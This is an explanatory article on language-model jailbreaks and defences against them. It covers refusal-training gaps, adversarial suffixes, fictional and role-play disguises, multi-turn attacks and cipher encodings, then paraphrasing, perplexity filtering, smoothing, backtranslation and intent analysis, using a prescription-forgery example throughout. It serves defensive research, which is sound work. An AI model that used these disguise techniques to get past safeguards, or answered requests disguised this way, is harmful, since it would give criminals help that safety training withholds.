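# Defending language models against jailbreaks by training and by paraphrasing prompts

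## What is a jailbreak, and where can a defence intervene?

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, written to make a large language model produce output that its developer trained it to refuse. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If a user asks one outright for help with a crime, it will usually decline, but a jailbreak puts the same request in a form that the model answers. One family of defences trains the model to resist such prompts. Another leaves the model unchanged and has a second language model reword each prompt before the first one receives it.

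*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave a more exact definition. The attacker starts from a prompt P that asks for forbidden output, submits a modified prompt P′, and succeeds if the reply to P′ is an on-topic answer to P. Most older attacks on machine learning cause a system to make mistakes, whereas a jailbreak gets a model to do something it does well but its developer didn't want it to do. Some organisations use the word more broadly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, defines a jailbreak as any technique that gets past a developer's safeguards, including filters outside the model.

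### Why refusal training leaves gaps

A language model acquires most of its knowledge and ability in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. Refusal training then uses ratings of its replies, given by people or other AI models, to make the model more likely to decline harmful requests. This works well against people who simply ask. When Wei and colleagues put 32 undisguised harmful requests to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models in early 2023, GPT-4 answered one and Claude answered none.

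Disguised requests did far better, and the researchers proposed two reasons, one of which they called competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and being safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a prompt's instructions can rule out the usual wording of a refusal. A model that follows them is more likely to begin an answer, and in ordinary text an answer that has begun rarely breaks off into a refusal. An attack of this type worked on 25% of the 32 requests with GPT-4. When the researchers inverted the instructions, it worked on none, which suggests that the conflict made the original attack succeed.

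Their other reason was mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. The clearest case involved a common computer encoding of text. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, mostly could not understand encoded requests and answered 3% of them. GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it could read them, and it answered 34%.

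Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data alone would not solve the problem. They also warned against relying on training to remove weaknesses one at a time. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. But for each of the 32 requests, some other attack in their collection succeeded.

This account is still a hypothesis. The researchers who proposed it could not inspect the training of the closed models they tested, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood. But *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses it as a working explanation, predicting from it that attacks a model resists individually may succeed in combination.

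Newer models are often, but not always, harder to jailbreak. In their survey *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attacks against ten models released between 2023 and 2025. On average, the attacks succeeded 59% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 17% against o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, but 62% against Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that all of them did worse under attack than in ordinary safety testing.

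FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison shows the same unevenness among current systems. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning a single method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyber attacks. Finding one cost less than $300 for Grok 4.5 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using their tools would have to spend more than $14,000. However, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak against GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance. FAR.AI also tested whole systems, including their filters, so the results don't show how much of the resistance comes from training.

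### What attacks look like

Some attacks are found by automated search. A program adds a string to a harmful request, changes the string piece by piece, and keeps the changes that make a refusal less likely. The resulting string, called an adversarial suffix, usually looks like gibberish. The search takes a lot of computing. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) allowed their attacker 513,000 evaluations of a model. But an attacker can run the search on a freely downloadable model, and the string it finds will often work on a commercial one.

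Other attacks disguise the harmful request in fluent, ordinary language, as part of a story, a research project or a role for the model to play. People wrote the early ones by hand. Attackers can now have another language model write them and revise them after each refusal, so new variants take little effort to produce.

A third approach spreads the request over several turns of a conversation. The user begins with innocent questions and moves gradually towards the harmful one, so that no single message has to look alarming. Kumari's 2026 newspaper article *Explained* cites Microsoft's finding that one such method could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. Xu and colleagues plausibly suggest that these attacks succeed because safety training mostly uses short, single-turn exchanges, which leaves the model with little practice in long conversations.

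An adversarial suffix depends on its exact characters, so rewording may well destroy it. But a faithful paraphrase could preserve a disguise written in fluent prose, because the disguise does not depend on exact wording. A defence that examines one message at a time may miss a conversation's gradual drift towards a harmful request.

### The path of a request

A user who wants help forging a medical prescription might present the request as research for a crime novel. Several things can happen to this text before the user receives a reply.

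The prompt first reaches any defence the developer has placed in front of the target model, the model that will answer. This defence may be a trained filter, a separate classifier that blocks prompts it recognises as harmful. It may instead be a paraphraser, a second language model that rewords the prompt and passes on the new version. Some paraphrasers are meant only to disrupt the attack. Others produce an intent-revealing rewrite, which removes the novel so that the target model can recognise the forgery and refuse. A harm-removing rewrite changes the request into a harmless one, such as a question about why prescriptions have security features, which the target model then answers. All defences in the pre-processing family act at this stage, before the target model receives anything.

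The user's text then joins the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which may include safety reminders, and both go into the target model. The model's response depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, and the training family of defences changes those weights. In adversarial training, developers train the model on attacked inputs before the user types anything. They either collect these inputs beforehand or produce them during training. If this works, the model refuses to help with the forgery despite the novel, without needing a defence outside the model.

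A defence can still intervene while the model is generating its reply, by steering the choice of each word or by stopping the reply midway. Once the reply is finished, a filter can check it and block or revise it before the user sees it.

Who can use a defence depends largely on where it intervenes. Changing the weights requires access to them, and developers must repeat the work for every model, though Xu and colleagues note that it then adds very little computation to each reply. A paraphraser can stand in front of almost any model, including one that a company rents from another company. But it has to run on every prompt, and it may garble honest requests.

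Wei and colleagues also argue that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a condition they call safety-capability parity. A filter cannot flag a harmful request written in an encoding it cannot decode. The same limitation presumably applies to a paraphraser, at least if its job is to work out what a disguised request means.

Both families of defence had been tried in image recognition, which Jain and colleagues took as their starting point. Researchers had tried cleaning manipulated images before a classifier received them, but attackers who knew how the cleaning worked could get round it. Adversarial training worked better and became the strongest known defence in several fields, but it tended to lower ordinary performance and protected against only a narrow class of attacks. Jain and colleagues suspected that the results might differ for text, because searching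 through discrete words is much harder than slightly adjusting pixels.

Developers can also combine defences at several points. For example, Anthropic defends Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, safety training, access controls and monitoring after the fact.

### How experiments score a defence

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the target model fulfils under attack. The judge that decides which replies count may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. In Xu and colleagues' formal definition, the judge compares the reply with the original harmful request without seeing the disguised version, which might hide what the attacker wanted.

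If an experimenter sends 100 attacked requests and the model fulfils 20 and refuses 80, the true ASR is 20%. But if the judge wrongly flags 5 of the 80 refusals as harmful, the experimenter reports an ASR of 25%. If the judge also misses 5 of the 20 real successes, the errors cancel and the reported ASR is 20%, which is correct even though ten of the verdicts are wrong.

The same kind of judge distorts the results more when the defence is good. If a defence cuts the real successes from 20 to 2, a judge that still misjudges one refusal in 16 wrongly counts about 6 of the 98 refusals as successes, and the reported ASR is about 8%. The defence has removed 90% of the successful attacks, but the reported ASR has fallen by only 68%, from 25% to 8%.

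Errors of this size are realistic. When Xu and colleagues compared automated judges with human labels, the best judge, a group of cooperating models, came within 0.34 percentage points of the human ASR. Two models trained specially for judging were off by about 8 points. Wei and colleagues avoided the problem by labelling about 5,500 replies by hand, with a third category for unclear cases. They did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so their figures show how often models failed to refuse, but not how useful the answers would have been to a criminal.

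A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless, so experimenters also need to measure utility (how well the defended model still does ordinary, harmless tasks) and over-refusal (its tendency to decline harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones). In an early example of over-refusal, Claude v1.3 declined even a harmless test question when it was written as role-play. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a set of test prompts, pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless counterpart to detect both successful attacks and over-refusal. Some over-refusal is deliberate. Anthropic set the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

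An ASR means little without a description of the attacker. A white-box attacker can see the weights of the model and its defence, while a black-box attacker can only send prompts and read replies. Jain and colleagues treat white-box robustness more as a goal than as a fair test for language models, partly because anyone with a model's weights could retrain it to stop refusing and wouldn't need a jailbreak. They focus on a case in between, where key parts of the defence stay secret, and they limit how much computation the attacker can use.

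Attackers also differ in whether they adapt to the defence. A static attack is prepared without regard to the defence being tested, such as a suffix found on an unprotected model and then sent through a paraphraser. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence or feedback from it. For example, an attacker who knows that prompts will be paraphrased can look for one that still works after rewording. Only a test with adaptive attacks can show whether a paraphraser that always defeats the old suffix also stops this attacker.

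## How does paraphrasing a prompt stop a jailbreak?

An adversarial suffix depends on an exact sequence of tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models read. The suffix usually has no meaning for a paraphraser to preserve, so the paraphraser is unlikely to reproduce that sequence. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of an honest request, so the target model can still answer it.

Suppose a user asks for help forging a medical prescription and adds a gibberish suffix. The paraphraser will probably drop the suffix and pass on a plain request for help with forgery, which the target model has learned to refuse.

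Jain and colleagues introduced this defence for chat models in September 2023, adapting to text the practice of cleaning manipulated images. Their results are now dated because they come from small, early models and a single type of attack. But their simple experiment makes it easy to see what paraphrasing does and where it fails.

### The original experiment

The researchers attacked Vicuna, Guanaco and Alpaca, three freely available chat models with about seven billion weights each. They searched for 20-token suffixes that worked on Vicuna and Guanaco, then used them against all three models. A one-line instruction told GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase each attacked prompt in at most 100 tokens. The researchers set its temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to 0.7, so the same prompt could produce a different paraphrase each time. They counted an attack as successful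 if the reply contained no phrases from a list of typical refusals.

| Target model | ASR with suffix | ASR with suffix, after paraphrasing | ASR for plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna, the suffix raised the attack success rate by 74 percentage points, and paraphrasing removed the entire increase. On Guanaco, paraphrasing removed all but two points of a 65-point increase. Paraphrasing mostly restores a model's ordinary refusal rate, so it could hardly help Alpaca, which answered almost every harmful request even without a suffix.

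The attack success rate for Alpaca fell slightly below its ordinary level, from 95% to 88%. The researchers found that GPT-3.5 sometimes answered a harmful request with an apology instead of a paraphrase. Alpaca then received the apology as its prompt instead of the request. An attacker therefore has to get past the refusal training of both models. A paraphraser that had not been trained to refuse would presumably not provide this protection.

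The scoring rule may have understated this effect. If Alpaca replied to an apology with an offer of help, the reply might contain none of the listed phrases, and the researchers would have counted it as a successful attack.

These attacks were static. In a separate test, an attacker with the paraphraser's weights could make it repeat a suffix exactly.

Paraphrasing also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. Jain and colleagues measured this with AlpacaEval, a test in which an automated judge compares how a model and an older OpenAI model respond to general instructions. Performance fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15% for Guanaco.

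Part of the loss probably occurred because GPT-3.5 occasionally answered a harmless instruction instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received the answer instead of the instruction, and thanked the user for the information. The limit of 100 tokens presumably contributed too, since a long prompt would have lost details. The researchers suspected that the loss would be larger for prompts containing examples for the model to imitate. This seems likely, because paraphrasing could easily disturb the pattern that the examples were meant to establish.

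### Two alternatives from the same study

Jain and colleagues compared paraphrasing with other simple defences, including an attempt at adversarial training that barely changed the ASR. Their perplexity filter worked much better against suffixes. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model:

log perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. The perplexity is 10 if every token has a probability of one in ten, and 10,000 if every token has a probability of one in 10,000, as might happen with gibberish.

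The filter flags any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at the highest value among the plain harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test collection, so by design the filter does not flag harmful requests written in normal English. They also tried a version that checks ten tokens at a time, which makes it harder for a long, fluent request to hide a short piece of gibberish.

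The basic and windowed filters both caught practically every suffix, but the basic filter also flagged 6% of harmless prompts on average, and the windowed filter flagged 9%. When Vicuna calculated perplexity, these rates were 11% and 15%. The researchers considered it untenable to discard about one harmless prompt in ten.

An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a suffix that is both effective and fluent, but this was difficult with the search methods of 2023. When the researchers gave fluency enough weight for the suffixes to pass the basic filter almost every time, only about 20% passed the windowed one. Any more weight made the attack ineffective. Shortening the suffixes from 20 tokens to ten raised the average attack success rate from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%.

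The other option, retokenisation, keeps the user's wording but divides it into tokens differently. For example, the model might receive "studying" as "study" and "ing". This should break up the token combinations that a suffix depends on, while leaving the text readable. The researchers got their best results by randomly skipping 40% of the steps that normally join small pieces of text into larger tokens. The ASR fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but retokenisation did not help Falcon, another small model.

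Retokenisation also raised the ASR of plain harmful requests on Vicuna from 6% to 11%. The researchers suggested that models learn to refuse harmful requests in their usual tokens and are worse at refusing them when the tokens change. This looks like another case of mismatched generalisation.

Another disadvantage of retokenisation is that, unlike paraphrasing, it requires control over how text enters the target model. This is presumably why *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) could not apply it to GPT-4.

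Jain and colleagues concluded that the most realistic way to use paraphrasing was with a detector. The detector flags suspicious prompts, and the paraphraser rewords only those. A user whose harmless prompt is flagged still gets an answer, though perhaps a slightly worse one, and unflagged prompts reach the target model unchanged.

Their figures give a rough idea of how much paraphrasing only flagged prompts limits the loss in performance. If the detector flags 9% of harmless prompts and paraphrasing lowers performance on those by 10%, the overall loss is about 1%. The real loss could be larger, because unusually worded prompts are more likely to trigger the detector and may also be harder to paraphrase. More seriously, a perplexity filter will not flag a jailbreak written in fluent prose, so the paraphraser would never receive it.

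### Tests against other attacks

Researchers who propose a new defence usually compare it with a few simple existing ones, called baselines, and paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 became a common choice. The most informative early comparison is by Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, who were testing a method that steers the first words of a reply towards a refusal. They used much the same paraphrasing set-up as Jain and colleagues, but tried six kinds of attack. Their results for Vicuna show how much the outcome depends on the attack:

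| Prompts sent to Vicuna | No defence | Perplexity filter | Retokenisation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests from AdvBench | 8% | 8% | 30% | 14% |
| Plain harmful requests from HEx-PHI | 17% | 15% | 33% | 23% |
| Adversarial suffixes (GCG) | 100% | 0% | 42% | 20% |
| Prompts revised by an attacking model (PAIR) | 88% | 88% | 76% | 26% |
| Readable prompts from an evolutionary search (AutoDAN) | 88% | 88% | 76% | 70% |
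| Prompts written partly by people and partly by a model (SAP30) | 83% | 83% | 72% | 58% |
| Jailbreak templates collected online | 40% | 40% | 53% | 32% |
| Nested fictional scenes (DeepInception) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The perplexity filter stopped every suffix but had no effect on the other five attacks. Paraphrasing was less effective against suffixes but helped against a wider range of attacks. It greatly reduced the success of PAIR, but had only a modest effect on AutoDAN and SAP30 and none on DeepInception.

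These ASRs also come from a search for refusal phrases, so Xu, Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. The ratings broadly agree with the table. Paraphrasing cut the average from 4.7 to 1.8 for suffixes and from 4.66 to 2.02 for PAIR. For DeepInception the average only fell from 3.62 to 3.60, so paraphrasing barely weakened the fictional scenes.

Plain harmful requests succeeded somewhat more often after paraphrasing. Some of this increase seems real, because the harm ratings also rose, from 1.34 to 1.58 on AdvBench. Perhaps the paraphraser replaced blunt words with milder ones that were less likely to cause a refusal.

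On Llama 2, which refuses far more often than Vicuna, paraphrasing reduced the ASR from 32% to 4% for suffixes and from 18% to 12% for PAIR. The ASR for templates collected online rose from 0% to 11%, but the harm rating rose only from 1.06 to 1.10, so most of these apparent successes were probably harmless replies that lacked a standard refusal phrase.

The study also confirmed that paraphrasing makes models less useful. Scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of how well models follow instructions, fell from 6.70 to 5.76 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 5.52 for Llama 2.

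*LightDefense* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports paraphrasing results for five of the same attacks on the same two models. All of its attack success rates and harm scores match the earlier study's exactly, even though it describes a different way of scoring harm. The researchers very probably reused the earlier figures, so the two papers should count as one measurement.

Yang and colleagues added results on XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Paraphrasing reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 92% to 55% on Vicuna and from 12% to 5% on Llama 2. The 92% for undefended Vicuna is hard to interpret because it is far higher than the 8% and 17% that Xu, Jiang and colleagues found for plain harmful requests.

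### Do fluent disguises survive?

Paraphrasing fails against DeepInception, perhaps because a faithful paraphrase keeps the fluent story that disguises the harmful request. A better paraphraser might do even worse, because it would preserve the story more accurately.

This doesn't explain why paraphrasing worked so well against PAIR, whose prompts are also fluent. PAIR's prompts may only just succeed, because the attacking model keeps revising its prompt and can stop as soon as the target model answers. A small change in wording may then be enough to make the target refuse again.

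*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), a study of the activity inside a model that leads to a refusal, provides some support for this. PAIR's prompts often partly activated the model's recognition of harm and its refusal, but too weakly to make it refuse reliably. Adversarial suffixes could leave the internal refusal signal strong. When the signal stays strong, the model may already be close to refusing, which would help explain why removing the suffix works.

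A newer experiment casts doubt on the idea that fluent disguises generally survive paraphrasing. In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 defences on Llama-3.1-8B, using 50 harmful requests and nine attacks. Paraphrasing reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 34% to 0.67%. AutoDAN's ASR fell from 76% to 0%, DeepInception's from 42% to 0%, and PAIR's from 22% to 2%. The only defence with a lower average ASR also refused every harmless prompt in a separate test. Adversarial suffixes, which Jain and colleagues had proposed paraphrasing to stop, never succeeded against the undefended model.

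Differences between the target models could explain much of the gap between this result and the one from 2024. Llama-3.1 refuses plain harmful requests more reliably than Vicuna, so it may be better able to recognise a harmful request once a paraphrase has weakened its disguise. The paraphrasers may also have differed. A paraphraser that refuses more often, or that leaves out the fictional frame when it summarises a long prompt, would stop attacks that a faithful one lets through.

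Two of the nine attacks hide the request in a cipher or in computer code. Paraphrasing cut their success rates from 40% to 2% and from 62% to 0%. These disguises depend on exact characters or formatting, much as a suffix does, so a paraphraser may fail to copy them.

The scoring method also matters. Mia and colleagues used a language model to judge the replies, checked its judgements by hand, and counted an attack as successful only if the reply gave meaningful help with the harmful request. If a paraphraser garbles a prompt and the target model gives a vague reply, the defence has worked under their rule, but the phrase-matching rule of the earlier studies counts the attack as successful unless the reply contains an apology or another listed phrase. Scoring cannot explain the whole difference, though, since GPT-4 also rated Vicuna's replies to the paraphrased DeepInception prompts as harmful.

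Garbling probably contributed to the 2026 result. Paraphrasing raised Llama-3.1's over-refusal rate from 8% to 33.2% on the safe prompts in XSTest, many of which resemble unsafe ones. The model's utility score, an average of ratings for relevance, quality and helpfulness, fell from 76% to 47%. Utility fell by a similar amount for Qwen3.5-4B, the other model in the study.

Paraphrasing seems to have disrupted elaborate attacks without making the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If it had made harmful intentions easier to recognise, the models should also have refused more of the plain harmful requests in XSTest. Instead, the ASR for these rose from 2.5% to 6.5% on Llama-3.1 and from 3.7% to 10.4% on Qwen. The increase on Llama-3.1 is only about eight prompts out of 200, but Xu, Jiang and colleagues had found the same pattern on Vicuna.

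## Can rewriting reveal what a disguised request is asking for?

Several later defences do more than paraphrase the prompt. Some alter the prompt in many ways and compare the target model's replies. Others turn the prompt or the model's reply into a short statement of what the user wants, then check whether the model would refuse that request.

### Voting over altered copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that adversarial suffixes are fragile. Some kinds of random change to 10% of a suffix's characters cut its attack success rate on Vicuna and Llama 2 to below 1%.

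A jailbreak might still work on one altered copy by chance, so SmoothLLM uses several. It changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy by inserting new ones, swapping existing ones for random ones, or overwriting one continuous stretch. It alters the whole prompt because the defender doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it begins. The target model replies to every copy, and a judge decides which replies are jailbroken. The user receives a randomly chosen reply from the majority.

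Let α be the probability that the attack fails on a randomly altered copy. With N copies, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to t = N

Here t is the number of copies on which the attack fails, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. Suppose there are five copies and the attack fails on each with probability 0.8. The chance that it fails on at least three is 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328, or about 94%. The attack therefore gets past the vote about 6% of the time, compared with 20% for a single altered copy.

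But voting only helps if the attack fails on most copies. If it fails on each copy with probability 0.4, it gets through 60% of the time with a single copy and 68% with a vote among five. This matters for fluent disguises, which can survive a few misspelled words.

A tie counts as safe, so with two copies the attack has to work on both. This probably explains why one extra call to the model helped so much. With 10% of characters swapped, two copies reduced the success rate of suffix attacks from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. With eight or more copies, the rate fell below 1% on both models.

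The researchers also offered a mathematical guarantee. It assumes that each suffix has a threshold, k, and that the attack fails exactly when at least k characters of the suffix have changed. The average attacked prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If k is 5, most copies will defeat the attack, and the formula above gives the chance that the vote will too.

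Real suffixes are unlikely to have such a sharp cut-off, and the guarantee doesn't cover fluent disguises. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic certificate for the same voting procedure.

Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM halved the ASR of PAIR, the attack in which another model keeps revising a fluent prompt, on Vicuna and GPT-4, and reduced it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. They also tried an adaptive suffix attack, searching for suffixes on an approximation of the defended model because random character changes prevent the usual search from working on it directly. These suffixes were no more successful than ordinary ones.

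The disadvantage is that the target model has to read damaged text even when the request is honest. An early abstract of *SmoothLLM* claimed that the method "avoids unnecessary conservatism", but the 2024 revision reports a loss of accuracy. With 20 copies of each prompt and only 5% of characters changed, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna and from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2.

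### Altering the copies without losing their meaning

In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) kept the vote but replaced the random characters with changes that mostly preserve meaning. Their method, SemanticSmooth, has seven such changes: correcting the spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating into French, summarising, paraphrasing, and reformatting the text with headings and lists. The target model makes the changes itself, then replies to each new version. A judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo in the experiments, classifies each reply as an answer or a refusal for the vote.

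A small network chooses which changes to make to each prompt. Its training rewarded choices that led the language model to refuse attacked prompts and answer harmless ones correctly. The training set contained 50 prompts with suffixes, 50 from PAIR and 50 harmless ones, all different from those in the test.

Their results for Vicuna under static attacks show how much the type of change matters. The last column gives the share of harmless instructions for which GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's reply to an older OpenAI model's.

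| Defence | ASR, suffixes | ASR, PAIR | ASR, AutoDAN | Preferred on harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.9% |
| SmoothLLM, swapped characters | 0% | 46% | 56% | 58.7% |
| Vote over paraphrases | 12% | 40% | 52% | 76.0% |
| Vote over summaries | 4% | 28% | 28% | 63.1% |
| Vote over changes chosen by the network | 2% | 20% | 26% | 84.4% |

Summaries worked better than paraphrases against both fluent attacks, probably because a summariser has to leave something out. In one example, PAIR had placed a request for help with fraud in a fictional world where crime was legal. The summary still mentioned fiction but omitted the claim that crime was legal, which made the request for help with fraud more obvious.

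Summaries also lose details that honest users care about. The network largely avoided this problem by favouring summaries and reformatting for attacked prompts, and spelling and tense changes for harmless ones. It seems to have learned to recognise suspicious prompts, and this carried over to AutoDAN, an attack it wasn't trained on. However, it did only slightly better against AutoDAN than summaries alone.

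Ji and colleagues also tested SemanticSmooth against adaptive attacks, in which PAIR and AutoDAN worked directly against the defended model. On Vicuna, the defence reduced the ASR from 76% to 34% for PAIR and from 90% to 42% for AutoDAN. It still helped, but much less than it did against static attacks. SemanticSmooth also needs three calls for each copy: one to rewrite the prompt, one to reply and one to judge. A vote among ten copies would take 30 calls, whereas an undefended model needs one.

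The same study suggests that some adversarial suffixes have a meaning that paraphrasing can preserve. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 prompts with suffixes, it dropped the suffix from only 17. In the other 83, it turned the gibberish into a readable instruction, such as to answer in a cheerful tone or present the answer as computer code. To check whether these readings were meaningful, the researchers showed people a reply and two paraphrased prompts, and asked which prompt had produced it. The participants chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some suffixes may therefore disguise a request much as a fluent jailbreak does, but in a form people can't read.

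### Inferring the request from the reply

All these versions of the prompt still derive from text that the attacker wrote. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, instead inferred the request from the target model's reply:

1. The target model answers the user's prompt. If it refuses, the user receives a standard refusal.
2. A second model reads only the reply and guesses what request could have produced it. If several requests are plausible, it gives the most harmful one.
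3. The target model answers the guessed request.
4. If it refuses, the user receives the standard refusal. Otherwise, the user receives the original reply from the first step.

Suppose a user gets past refusal training by presenting prescription forgery as research for a novel. A reply useful to a forger has to explain how to forge a prescription. The second model sees this reply but not the cover story, so it will probably guess that someone asked how to forge a prescription. The target model has learned to refuse this plain request.

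The attacker can still influence the reply, but only through the target model, and making the reply look innocent may also make it useless. Honest users also benefit because they receive a reply to their own prompt rather than to a garbled version of it.

Sometimes the second model guesses badly, and the target model then refuses a request that nobody made. To prevent this, the researchers checked how probable the beginning of the original reply would be if the user had really sent the guessed request:

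(1/N) × Σ log P(oᵢ | s′, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁)

Here s′ is the guessed request, o₁ to o_N are the first N tokens of the reply, and P is the target model's probability for each. If the average is below −2, the guess fits poorly, so the defence ignores it and returns the original reply. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, the ten-point test of instruction following, fell from 6.80 to 6.11 without this check and to 6.34 with it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's and Llama 2's scores fell by about 0.1 points.

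The researchers compared the method with SmoothLLM and with paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 50 harmful requests. They reported the share of attacks stopped, which the table converts to ASRs:

| Target model and attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, suffixes | 92% | 8% | 16% | 2% |
| Vicuna, AutoDAN | 96% | 76% | 70% | 4% |
| Vicuna, static PAIR | 92% | 24% | 20% | 6% |
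| Vicuna, adaptive PAIR | 92% | 98% | 96% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, static PAIR | 64% | 30% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, adaptive PAIR | 64% | 72% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, persuasive prompts (PAP) | 92% | 80% | 62% | 30% |

Backtranslation did best in every row, and its advantage was largest against AutoDAN, where the other two defences hardly worked. When PAIR had access to the defended system's responses, SmoothLLM and paraphrasing gave Vicuna no protection, while backtranslation still stopped more than half of the attacks. But PAIR was limited to 20 conversations of three attempts each per request, so an attacker with more attempts might do better.

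The scoring was generous to all the defences. For every attack except the persuasive prompts, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack, even though a reply that scored 9 could still be dangerous.

Wang, Bai and colleagues point out that the method can fail if the target model has no safety training, because it won't refuse the guessed request either. It can also fail if an attack makes the target reply in a cipher, because the second model may be unable to work out what the reply is about. They didn't test white-box attacks designed to defeat the defence. The check for bad guesses is another weakness. When it rejects a guess, it lets the original reply through, so a harmful reply that begins in an unexpected way might escape even if the second model guessed the request correctly.

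The 80 harmless prompts in MT-Bench are also a weak test of over-refusal. The second model is told to choose the most harmful plausible request. That instruction is unlikely to affect a question about travel, but it could easily affect a pharmacist's question about how to spot forged prescriptions.

The method needs two extra calls, one to guess the request and another to see whether the target model refuses it. The second can stop after a few words, once it is clear whether the model is refusing.

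### Asking the target model what the user wants

Backtranslation can start only after the model has written a complete reply, which may already contain harmful material. Intention analysis avoids this by adding a step before the reply, in which the target model identifies what the user essentially wants and then uses that analysis to answer. The method depends on the model both recognizing the disguised request and acting on that recognition.

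*SAID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the decision to answer or refuse more explicit. The target model first reduces the prompt to one or more short statements of what the user wants, ignoring stories, examples and formatting. SAID divides prompts longer than 500 tokens into segments and summarises each one separately. It then puts a short phrase in front of each statement and sends the result back to the target model. If the model refuses any of these, the user receives a refusal; otherwise, the model answers the original prompt.

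The wording of the short opening phrase makes a surprising difference. The researchers generated 50 candidates and, for each target model, chose the one that made it refuse the most harmful requests without becoming much less useful on harmless ones. On Guanaco, the plain phrase "Can I" worked well, while a longer and more polite opening stopped far fewer harmful requests. The forger's prompt might become "Can I forge a medical prescription?", which omits the novel used to justify the request.

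Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested six attacks and had a GPT model rate the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. SAID reduced the average rating from 4.34 to 1.05 on Vicuna-7B, from 4.16 to 1.27 on Guanaco and from 1.55 to 1.03 on Llama 2. For DeepInception, the attack based on nested fictional scenes, paraphrasing raised the rating on Vicuna-7B from 3.68 to 3.88, while SAID lowered it to 1.00. On Guanaco, SAID lowered the DeepInception rating from 4.54 only to 1.94.

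When the researchers tested SAID on Guanaco, adding one component at a time, summarising the whole prompt did little against DeepInception because the harmful request was spread across a long story. Splitting the prompt into segments and adding the short phrase both helped. This suggests that finding the request and getting the model to refuse it are partly separate problems.

In a direct comparison, intention analysis was about as safe as SAID on three of the four models, but made them less useful. On Llama 2 it had the best possible harm rating, 1.00, but the quality of replies to ordinary requests fell from 4.06 to 2.41 out of 5, compared with 4.00 under SAID. These figures come from SAID's developers, who had less reason to get the best results from a competing method.

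A short prompt with one intention needs two extra calls, one to summarise it and one to test the summary. Long prompts need an extra call for each segment and for each intention found.

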